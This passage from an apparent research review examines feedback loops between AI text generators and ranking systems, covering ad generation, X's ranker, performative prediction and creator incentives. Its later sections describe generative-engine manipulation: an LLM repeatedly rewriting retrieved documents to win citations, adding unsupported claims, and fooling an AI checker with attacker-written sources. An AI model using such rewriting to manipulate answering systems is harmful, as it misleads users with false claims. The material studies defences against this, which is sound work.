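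In a live test covering more than 140,000 advertisers, the new descriptions raised advertising revenue by 0.74%, and the share that human raters gave the top grade rose by 7 percentage points. Baidu has used the system for most of its traffic since late May 2026. By June, the share of top grades across the platform was 9 percentage points higher than in early May. This is encouraging evidence that text from a generator trained on clicks can improve, but a month is a short time to observe a feedback loop. The click predictor was updated daily, but the generator may not have been.

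In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the generator in another Baidu system on predicted conversions and reported 9.19% more conversions per view than with the previous system. They note that such training tends to settle on a few high-scoring phrases, which people tire of seeing. They therefore penalized common sequences of two to ten words, along with misleading or exaggerated claims. Both penalties depend on the operator noticing the problem and writing a rule for it.

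*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes an operator that uses a model trained on earlier randomized tests to guide its search for good marketing text, but makes the final selection with a new live experiment. This protects against the model's prediction errors, but not against text that performs well because it misleads people.

### How much ranked content is AI-written

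The loop would have little effect on search results if AI-written pages were rare there, however well generators had learned. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search marketing firm Graphite estimated that about half of new English-language articles on the web were AI-generated by late 2024, after which the share levelled off. In a companion analysis, Graphite found that only 14% of the articles ranking in Google's search results were AI-generated.

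These estimates depend on a detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI-generated and missed 0.6% of AI articles in Graphite's own test. Correcting for those error rates leaves the first figure near one half but lowers the second to about 10%. The detector may make more errors on text that people and AI wrote together, or on text from newer models. The figures are also more than a year old and come from a company that sells search marketing.

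The gap between one half and one tenth doesn't prove that Google demotes text because AI wrote it. Generated articles may appear more often on new sites with few links, where human-written articles would also rank poorly. The figures also don't apply to shops and feeds. Amazon's count of AI-made listings, for instance, doesn't measure what share of the listings shoppers see are AI-made.

### Whether ranking favours false content

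The laboratory experiments on deception have no direct counterpart on a platform. The nearest evidence concerns how rankers treat unreliable sources, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the posts. Li and Gao cite earlier audits that found X's algorithm amplified low-credibility content. Such audits compare what people see with and without the algorithm, but they can't show which part of it causes the amplification.

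Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker from the company's published code. The ranker predicts how likely a user is to reply to a post, repost it or like it, and adds up these probabilities with weights of 13.5, 1 and 0.5. The researchers also included quote posts, with a weight of 2. They call replies and quotes reflective, because both require writing something, and likes and reposts reactive, but a weighted sum treats the two kinds as interchangeable.

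The dataset contained 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. About 2% linked to a news source that could be classified as low or high in credibility. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46% on high-credibility posts. This difference comes from real data, not the simulation.

Their remedy is a gate that holds back posts with little predicted reflective engagement:

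score = (weighted sum) × σ((S_slow − θ)/scale).

S_slow is the part of the sum that comes from replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A post keeps nearly all of its score if it is well above the threshold and loses most of the score if it is well below.

They tested the gate only in a simulation, calibrated so that engagement resembled the real data. With θ between 1 and 2, low-credibility posts' share of exposure fell by 5% to 8% in relative terms. Together with the reported gains for high-credibility posts, the 8% fall implies a drop from about 44% to 41% of exposure in the test set. Changing the weights did much less. Of 2,083 combinations, about three quarters helped low-credibility posts, and none reached 80% of the gate's effect.

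The simulation supports the gate's overall effect more strongly than it supports the proposed mechanism. Under the 2023 weights, a post that every user would like and repost gains 1.5 points from those actions, about as much as it would gain if its chance of a reply rose by 11 percentage points. In the matched sample, likes and reposts supplied only about a seventh of the average low-credibility post's score, so the gate had little reactive engagement to hold back. Li and Gao also tried a placebo gate based on likes and reposts. Its reduction in low-credibility posts' relative exposure was 12.1 simulated views smaller than the real gate's. The real gate's reduction was 37.8 views in the main test, so the placebo seems to have achieved about two thirds of the effect. Much of the benefit may therefore come from favouring posts with high predicted engagement of any kind.

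Low-credibility posts in the labelled sample received on average a third as many views as high-credibility posts, so the data also do not show that X gave unreliable sources more exposure than reliable ones. However, mainstream outlets may have more followers, so this comparison does not rule out that the algorithm favours unreliable sources. Where the paper describes the gate as narrowing a gap, this means that low-credibility posts, which already had fewer views, lose exposure relative to the others.

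A source's credibility is also different from the truth of its claims. Among 400 posts checked by a language model, the gate demoted misleading posts slightly less than others. The same held for 851 posts with notes from X's crowd-sourced fact-checking programme, whose contributors had rated nearly all of them misleading. Adding a text classifier to the gate helped demote misleading posts, but the researchers had trained the classifier on only 400 examples. They present the gate as a way to limit reactive amplification, not as a misinformation detector.

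Finally, the ranker stays fixed in the simulation, and producers don't adapt their posts. Li and Gao argue that the gate would be hard to manipulate because replies take more effort than likes. That holds for people, but a language model can write a thoughtful-looking reply almost as easily as a program can click a button. Producers could also provoke real replies with annoying posts, as publishers reportedly did on Facebook when comments became valuable.

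### Successive updates on both sides

The last of the four links has the weakest evidence. Randomized experiments support the effect of ranking on clicks and the effect of click training on generators. The evidence that producers adapt comes mostly from what they told Facebook. None of these studies measured on a live platform whether a ranker and generators that learn together come to favour false content.

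None of these studies follows successive updates on both sides, either. The search experiment altered the ranking but gave websites no chance to respond. The Facebook and TikTok experiments updated the generator once. At Baidu, the click predictor learned daily and the generator was trained against it, but Wei and colleagues report only the improvement over the old descriptions, not how the predictor and generator changed each other.

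Even a long record might not show whether a generator or a ranking system caused a change in content. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that its video generation tools reached an annual revenue rate of $10 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and reports that Meta had also doubled the processing capacity of its advertisement ranking model. If advertisements had become more or less truthful that quarter, either development could have been the cause.

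An operator could separate the ranker's effect from the generator's by comparing four groups, one for each combination of old or new ranker with old or new generator. Dividing shoppers at random would not be enough, because sellers would adapt to both rankers at once. The groups would have to be separate markets, such as countries or product categories. The operator would have to keep them apart through several rounds of retraining, which means withholding a better ranker from some markets for months.

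Outsiders can do even less. A browser extension can reorder results for its own users, but 85 people are far too few for any publisher to notice and respond to. Published code, like X's, lets researchers rebuild a ranker but not recover the logs the company used to train it. Researchers would also need the dates of every update, which the platform has, and a record of which pages came from which generator, which the generator's developer may have. Finally, they would need some way to check the claims on those pages, but for many products only buyers ever find out whether the claims are true.

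## Interventions: what has been proved and tested

An operator that retrains its ranker is always reacting to what sellers did last. It could instead look for the performative optimum by predicting how sellers will react to each assistant it might deploy.

### Planning for the response

Retraining can go wrong even when it converges smoothly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, describe a loop in which the data always equal Lθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Retraining multiplies the model by ρ each round, so it converges to θ = 0 whenever ρ is below 1. The performative risk is

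PR(θ) = γ(½ − ρ)θ².

If ρ is between ½ and 1, this risk is highest at θ = 0, and retraining reliably settles on the worst possible model.

More generally, Miller and colleagues proved that the performative risk of a strongly convex loss is convex if ρ is at most ½ and deploying the average of two models produces data that are no harder to predict, for any fixed model, than a mixture of the two models' own data. Convexity means that a search for the optimum can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. For some losses, such as squared error when the model shifts the outcome in proportion to θ, the risk is convex however strong the feedback is.

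The operator can observe the risk only of models it has deployed, so the search can be slow even when the risk is convex. The paper's two-stage method reduces the number of observations needed. It assumes that deploying θ shifts every data point by the same amount, so that z = z₀ + Mθ. In the first stage, the operator deploys randomly chosen models, estimates M by least squares, and then deploys θ = 0 to collect examples of z₀. In the second stage, it searches for the best θ on a computer, using z₀ + Mθ as the predicted data. To get within Δ of the lowest risk with d parameters, the method needs on the order of d/Δ data points, while trial and error needs about d²/Δ². With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, these come to 1,000 and a million, ignoring constants.

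The same idea works in the coin example, where the assistant's score influences what shoppers buy. Suppose 70% of shoppers buy a well-specified lamp when the operator deploys θ = 0, and 76% buy it when the operator deploys θ = 0.3. The difference implies a = 0.2. The operator can then calculate the optimal θ, one third, without having deployed it.

In the credit-scoring simulator, the two-stage method needed a few thousand data points, while a trial-and-error method had not fully converged after a million. Retraining ended up clearly less accurate than either. The two-stage method was only slightly less accurate at a sensitivity of 100, which no theorem covers. However, the simulated applicants reacted exactly as the method assumes.

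### When the prediction is wrong

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, studied what happens when the assumed reaction is wrong. The operator picks a family of possible reactions, fits it to data from random deployments, and optimizes as if the best-fitting reaction were true. Lin and Zrnic proved that the resulting risk exceeds the optimum by at most twice the sum of two errors. The first is statistical and shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n data points. The second is the largest gap between the true performative risk and the risk under the best reaction in the family, and more data can't reduce it.

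Methods that assume nothing about how sellers react avoid the error of modeling that reaction incorrectly, but they learn much more slowly. One such method has a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of parameters. With a million data points and ten parameters, this is 0.28, compared with 0.001 for 1/√n. A somewhat wrong model of sellers can therefore be more useful than no model.

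The guarantee still becomes uninformative quite easily. Suppose 90% of sellers react as the operator assumes and the rest react arbitrarily. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound then allows an excess loss of 0.4, although predicting 50% for every lamp would give a squared error of 0.25. The method did better in simulations than the bound suggests. When Lin and Zrnic gave it the wrong formula for people's costs, it still converged quickly, but to a suboptimal model.

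Both methods also assume that the reaction stays the same while the operator measures it. Lin and Zrnic leave changing reactions to later work. For an assistant with ten adjustable weights, the operator needs 11 deployments to measure a straight-line reaction, and it has to keep each one in place until sellers have adapted. At two weeks each, this takes five months, during which sellers' generators may change several times and shoppers have to use randomly chosen assistants.

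A plan based on an outdated measurement of how generators react can do worse than retraining. Suppose generators start writing full specifications for bad lamps too, so that a in the coin example changes from 0.2 to −0.2. The planned model, θ = 1/3, now has an average squared error of 0.272, which is worse than predicting 50% for everything. Retraining would settle at θ = 0.167, with an error of 0.222. Retraining also uses old data, but the next log corrects it, whereas the plan stays wrong until the operator measures the reaction again.

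Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an operator does not need live experiments if it knows how sellers react well enough to simulate it. Language models could simulate the sellers, but the operator would have to check them against real sellers each time the real generators changed.

### What stricter rules cost honest producers

In strategic classification, designers who anticipate how people will adapt to a rule usually set a higher bar. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measured how this affects qualified people in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define a rule's social burden as the average effort or money a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not that person chooses to spend it.

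"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that if a rule is more accurate, after people react to it, than the cut-off that would be best without gaming, it also imposes a higher burden on them. The proof assumes that people need more effort to look more likely to be qualified, and none to look less likely. Every rule is then equivalent to a cut-off on the probability of being qualified. The operator can gain accuracy only by raising that cut-off, which doesn't make acceptance easier for anyone.

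For example, suppose sellers' probabilities of having a good lamp are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Acceptance is worth 1, and looking 10 percentage points more likely to have a good lamp costs 0.4. If the cut-off is 50%, sellers who start as low as 25% pay to get in, and 69% of the operator's decisions are correct. A cut-off of 75% keeps out everyone who started below 50% and raises accuracy to 75%, but it more than triples the burden, from 0.17 to 0.56.

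The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their features. Suppose some sellers have equally good lamps but write by hand, at twice the cost. Their burden is double the others' at any cut-off, so the gap also grows from 0.17 to 0.56. At the higher cut-off, an average good seller who writes by hand would have to spend 1.13, more than acceptance is worth. Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so under an assumed cost per point, a higher cut-off widened the gap in burden between them.

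The trade-off may be less strict when the operator can choose among many models. In experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found the highest burdens at moderate accuracy and lower burdens for the most accurate models. Models with similar accuracy also imposed very different burdens, so an operator could compare their burdens before choosing a model.

### Paying for what a page adds

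The operator can also change what it rewards. Platforms that share revenue with creators usually pay in proportion to engagement. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) proved that this can leave many users without anything they want. The result covers every rule under which more relevant content earns at least as much as less relevant content and the total payout never falls when one creator's content becomes more relevant.

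Suppose ten sellers can each make one kind of lamp. Of 20 shoppers, 11 want a desk lamp, and the other nine each want a different special lamp. If all ten sellers make desk lamps and share the sales equally, each sells 1.1 lamps on average. A seller who switched to a special lamp would sell only one, so nobody switches, and nine shoppers go without. In large markets of this kind, when users pay attention to the top K results, at least 1/(K + 1) of the possible benefit is lost, which means at least half when K = 1.

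Yao and colleagues propose a rule under which the reward depends only on a page's rank and on the match scores of that page and the ones below it. If σ_k is the match score of the page at rank k, and r_k is the attention that users give to that rank, the page at rank i earns

r_i(σ_i − σ_(i+1)) + r_(i+1)(σ_(i+1) − σ_(i+2)) + …

A page earns what users would lose if it disappeared and every page below it moved up one place. When shoppers look only at the first result, each of ten identical desk lamps earns nothing, because removing one would leave shoppers with an identical lamp. A lamp that is the only one of its kind earns the full value of its match, so sellers offer different kinds of lamps.

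Total welfare (users' benefit minus creators' costs) is a potential function for this game, so welfare rises under better-response dynamics until the creators settle. They may settle at a local maximum that no single creator can improve on, though several moving together could. In simulations, including some with MovieLens data, the new rule produced more welfare than the usual rules.

The operator must either know how much attention each rank gets or tune the payments in a simulation of creators. The theory also assumes that match scores are accurate. If a false claim raises a lamp's score, the operator ends up paying for the claim. The operator must also control payments, not just exposure, because the total payout has to fall when too many creators make the same thing. A shop could perhaps do this through its fees.

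### Training a recommender for variety

A platform that doesn't pay creators can still influence them through the way it trains its ranker. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, trained a recommender to maximize

accuracy on present content + λ × diversity of content after creators respond.

One model represents content and users' tastes as vectors of length 1. If a creator's content is x and the recommender estimates their audience's average taste as v, the model predicts that the creator will move in the direction of v + 2αx, where α sets the penalty for changing content. The recommender can often represent users' tastes in several ways with similar accuracy, so it can choose one that leads creators with different audiences to make more distinct content.

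Researchers simulated ten rounds of retraining and response using Yelp data with 236 users and 1,520 restaurants. Training for accuracy alone reduced diversity by about 40%. When they let ranking accuracy fall to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect order, training that anticipated responses quickly doubled diversity. Training that rewarded only the diversity of present content preserved about 80% of diversity. When they removed the reward for diversity after five rounds, diversity fell immediately, so the operator would have to keep the reward in place.

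The method depends on creators having different audiences. If two creators have exactly the same audience and there is no penalty for changing content (α = 0), both move to the same v whatever the recommender does. In synthetic tests, diversity collapsed when α was below 1. On the Yelp data the method still worked at α = 0.1, so there is no general threshold, but generators make content easier to change, which lowers α and works against the method. The simulated restaurants also responded according to the formula assumed in training, and real restaurants might not.

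### Adding chance to a ranking

Adding randomness to a ranking can reduce the effort producers put into outranking each other. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) models applicants competing for a fixed number of places at a school, but the model can also describe a shop that shows 20 of 100 lamps. A seller's score depends on skill and effort, and sellers prefer to make less effort. In equilibrium, effort never changes who gets what, because a more skilled seller can always match a less skilled one with less effort.

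With the paper's illustrative functions, sellers spend 65% of the value of all the exposure on effort if the shop always shows the top 20 lamps, and 29% if it shows a random 20 of the top 50. But the random choice also lowers the average skill of the sellers that shoppers see from the 90th percentile to the 75th, and halves the average score of the lamps. The lower scores are a loss for a school that values effort, whereas a shop whose sellers spend their effort on gaming the ranking loses only from the drop in skill.

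Liu and colleagues proved that among rules with a single cut-off, the school always does at least as well without randomness. But with two cut-offs, some randomness can benefit the school if a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, because it makes them compete harder. Randomness also helps a group that gets lower scores for the same effort, as sellers without a generator might. It narrows the welfare gap between equally skilled members of the two groups, at least among those skilled enough to pass the cut-off in either group. Pure chance gives the disadvantaged group the best access, because effort then has no effect on the outcome.

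### A repeated game over citations

The interventions so far treat content as points or scores. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) had language models write real text over several rounds while a platform adjusted its defence. In each round, a generator with access to the platform's previous defence rewrote some of the five documents retrieved for a query. Without access to the generator's instructions, the platform compared each document before and after the rewrite, inferred the rules the generator had followed, and updated its defence. The language model that wrote the answers wasn't retrained.

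In the mathematical version of the game, document i has quality q_i and contains an amount of manipulation m_i. The platform's shares of citations follow a softmax of the scores

bq_i − αm_i + other factors,

where b is the weight on quality and α is the strength of the penalty for manipulation. The generator's owner wants citations at a low rewriting cost. The platform wants to cut the rewritten documents' citations without penalizing good content by mistake. If the penalty is small, the best one for the platform is approximately

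α* = max(0, (B − hr)/C).

Here r is the correlation between quality and manipulation, B measures how much a slight penalty cuts the rewritten documents' citations, h measures the harm from penalizing good content, and C is a positive number that limits how strong the penalty should get. With B = 1, h = 2 and C = 1, the best penalty is 1 when quality and manipulation are uncorrelated (r = 0), 0.5 when r = 0.25, and 0 when r is 0.5 or more.

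The platform recognizes manipulation by surface cues, such as headings and confident phrasing, and penalizes documents that have them. When good documents have more of these cues than bad ones, the penalty removes useful sources, so the platform is better off weakening it. The weaker penalty also benefits bad documents that have the same cues.

Xu and colleagues found that the effect of an updated defence is roughly proportional to (1 − e)sα, where e is the error in the inferred rules, s is the amount of manipulation and α is the strength of the penalty. If e is 0.3 and the penalty is at half strength, the defence has 35% of its full effect. The formula applies to small changes around a given state and doesn't show that an equilibrium exists for a generator that can write anything.

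The researchers then ran the game for five rounds on shopping queries with AutoGEO, an existing generator. The platform's defence labelled suspicious documents, moved them down the list and warned the answering model about them. After the first few rounds, the rewritten documents were worse than the originals, and the defence lost most of its effect. In a document about video games, the early edits were mild, but later ones added unsupported details such as "over 100 unique dinosaurs". By the fifth round, the document contained four to six unsupported claims.

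That example is a single document, and the harm to the average answer is much less clear. Under the standard defence, the answers' depth, as rated by a language model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.503 in the first round to 0.513 in the fifth, and their clarity fell only from 0.551 to 0.549.

### Crediting facts that a checker can trace

Producers can learn from a penalty what to avoid, but not what would be useful instead, so Xu and colleagues added a credit called verifiable-content rewards (VCR). A language model compares the document before and after the rewrite and counts the facts that the original supports and the rewrite makes easier to find. For a page about earbuds, stating the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight would earn credit for three facts, while calling them "industry-leading" would earn none and could count as manipulation.

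The platform subtracts this credit, up to a cap, from the document's suspicion score. It then lists all the documents, least suspicious first, without removing any, and warns the answering model about the suspected tricks.

The researchers compared VCR with the earlier warning defence, a filter for suspicious phrases, and outright removal of suspicious documents. They scored each defence by adding two percentages: the share of the rewritten documents' visibility that the defence removes, and the change in visibility compared with no rewriting. VCR had the highest score in all nine combinations of three query sets and three answering models, beating the strongest alternative by 12.1 points on average. The margin averaged about 21 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.5 with the other two models.

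This score is a poor measure of benefit, however. Let g₀ be the visibility without rewriting, g₁ the visibility with rewriting but no defence, and g₂ the visibility with both. The two percentages then add up to

g₂(1/g₀ − 1/g₁).

If rewriting raises visibility, a defence that removes less visibility gets a higher score. VCR scored 16.6 for shopping queries answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The reported percentages imply that the rewrites produced under VCR would have gained 19% in visibility without a defence, and that the defence reduced this gain to 2%. Applying no defence to the same rewrites would have scored 19.4. Under the warning defence, the rewrites gained less than 1% even before the defence acted, so the score was bound to be low.

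Direct ratings of quality are better evidence, but they show a smaller improvement. On shopping queries, a language model rated the factuality of rewritten documents at 0.82 under VCR, compared with 0.78 to 0.79 under the alternatives. The average rating of the answers was 0.520, compared with 0.506 to 0.515. In the example about video games, the final document had one unsupported claim instead of four to six.

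The mechanism seems to need both the penalty and the credit. Without the penalty, generators collected credit while continuing to manipulate, and the combined score turned negative. Without the credit, the score stayed near zero. When the researchers told the generator how the credit worked, the score fell but remained well above that of the warning defence.

VCR depends on an AI checker, which was GPT-4o-mini in the main tests. Two other models gave different amounts of credit, but both gave more to rewrites made under VCR than to those made under the warning defence. A checker can still miscount, and a producer could split one fact into several to collect more credit, up to the cap. The checker also missed a substantial share of the invented claims when it relied on a supporting page that the attacker had written.

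The mechanism also needs a copy of each document from before the rewrite, so a new page can't earn credit. It checks whether that copy supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a seller could publish a plain page that calls a flickering lamp flicker-free, then earn credit for moving the claim to the top. VCR therefore discourages false claims that a generator adds, but not those already in the original. Catching those would require a trusted outside source, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

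### The levers compared

The table also includes levers from earlier sections. "Stability only" means a lever helps the ranker or the producers settle without favouring better pages. "Content" means readers get more useful, varied or reliable content in the proof or test. A few levers do neither directly.

| Lever | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or slower updates | Overshooting after each retraining | Proofs and worked examples | Slower response to real changes; no help against runaway growth | Stability only |
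| Random mixture of rankers | No single stable model, or none that can be found quickly | Proof for convex losses | Many deployments; sellers keep facing new rankers | Stability only |
| Smoother exposure, such as linear attribution | Endless rewriting when the winner takes all | Proof for the linear rule in some settings; simulations for softmax | Weaker reward for relevance | Stability only |
| Planning for the response | Retraining that settles on a poor model | Proofs and simulations | Random deployments; outdated estimates | Operator's loss |
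| Higher cut-offs | Unqualified producers who pay to pass | Proof; case study of credit scores | Higher burden on honest producers | Accuracy of decisions |
| Paying for what a page adds | Crowding into popular topics | Proof and simulations | Accurate match scores; control over payments | Stability and content |
| Training for variety | Content that becomes more alike | Simulation with Yelp data | Some ranking accuracy; permanent upkeep | Content |
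| Randomized ranking | Wasted effort on outranking others | Proof | Less skilled producers shown | Producers' costs and access |
| Removing low-quality producers | Slow learning that discourages effort | Proof | True quality must be visible; mistakes remove good producers | Content |
| Gate based on replies and quotes | Amplification of unreliable sources | Simulation with data from X | Generated or provoked replies could defeat it | Content, if producers don't adapt |
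| Credit for supported facts | Unsupported claims added to win citations | Simulated game with real text | AI checker; earlier copies of pages | Content |
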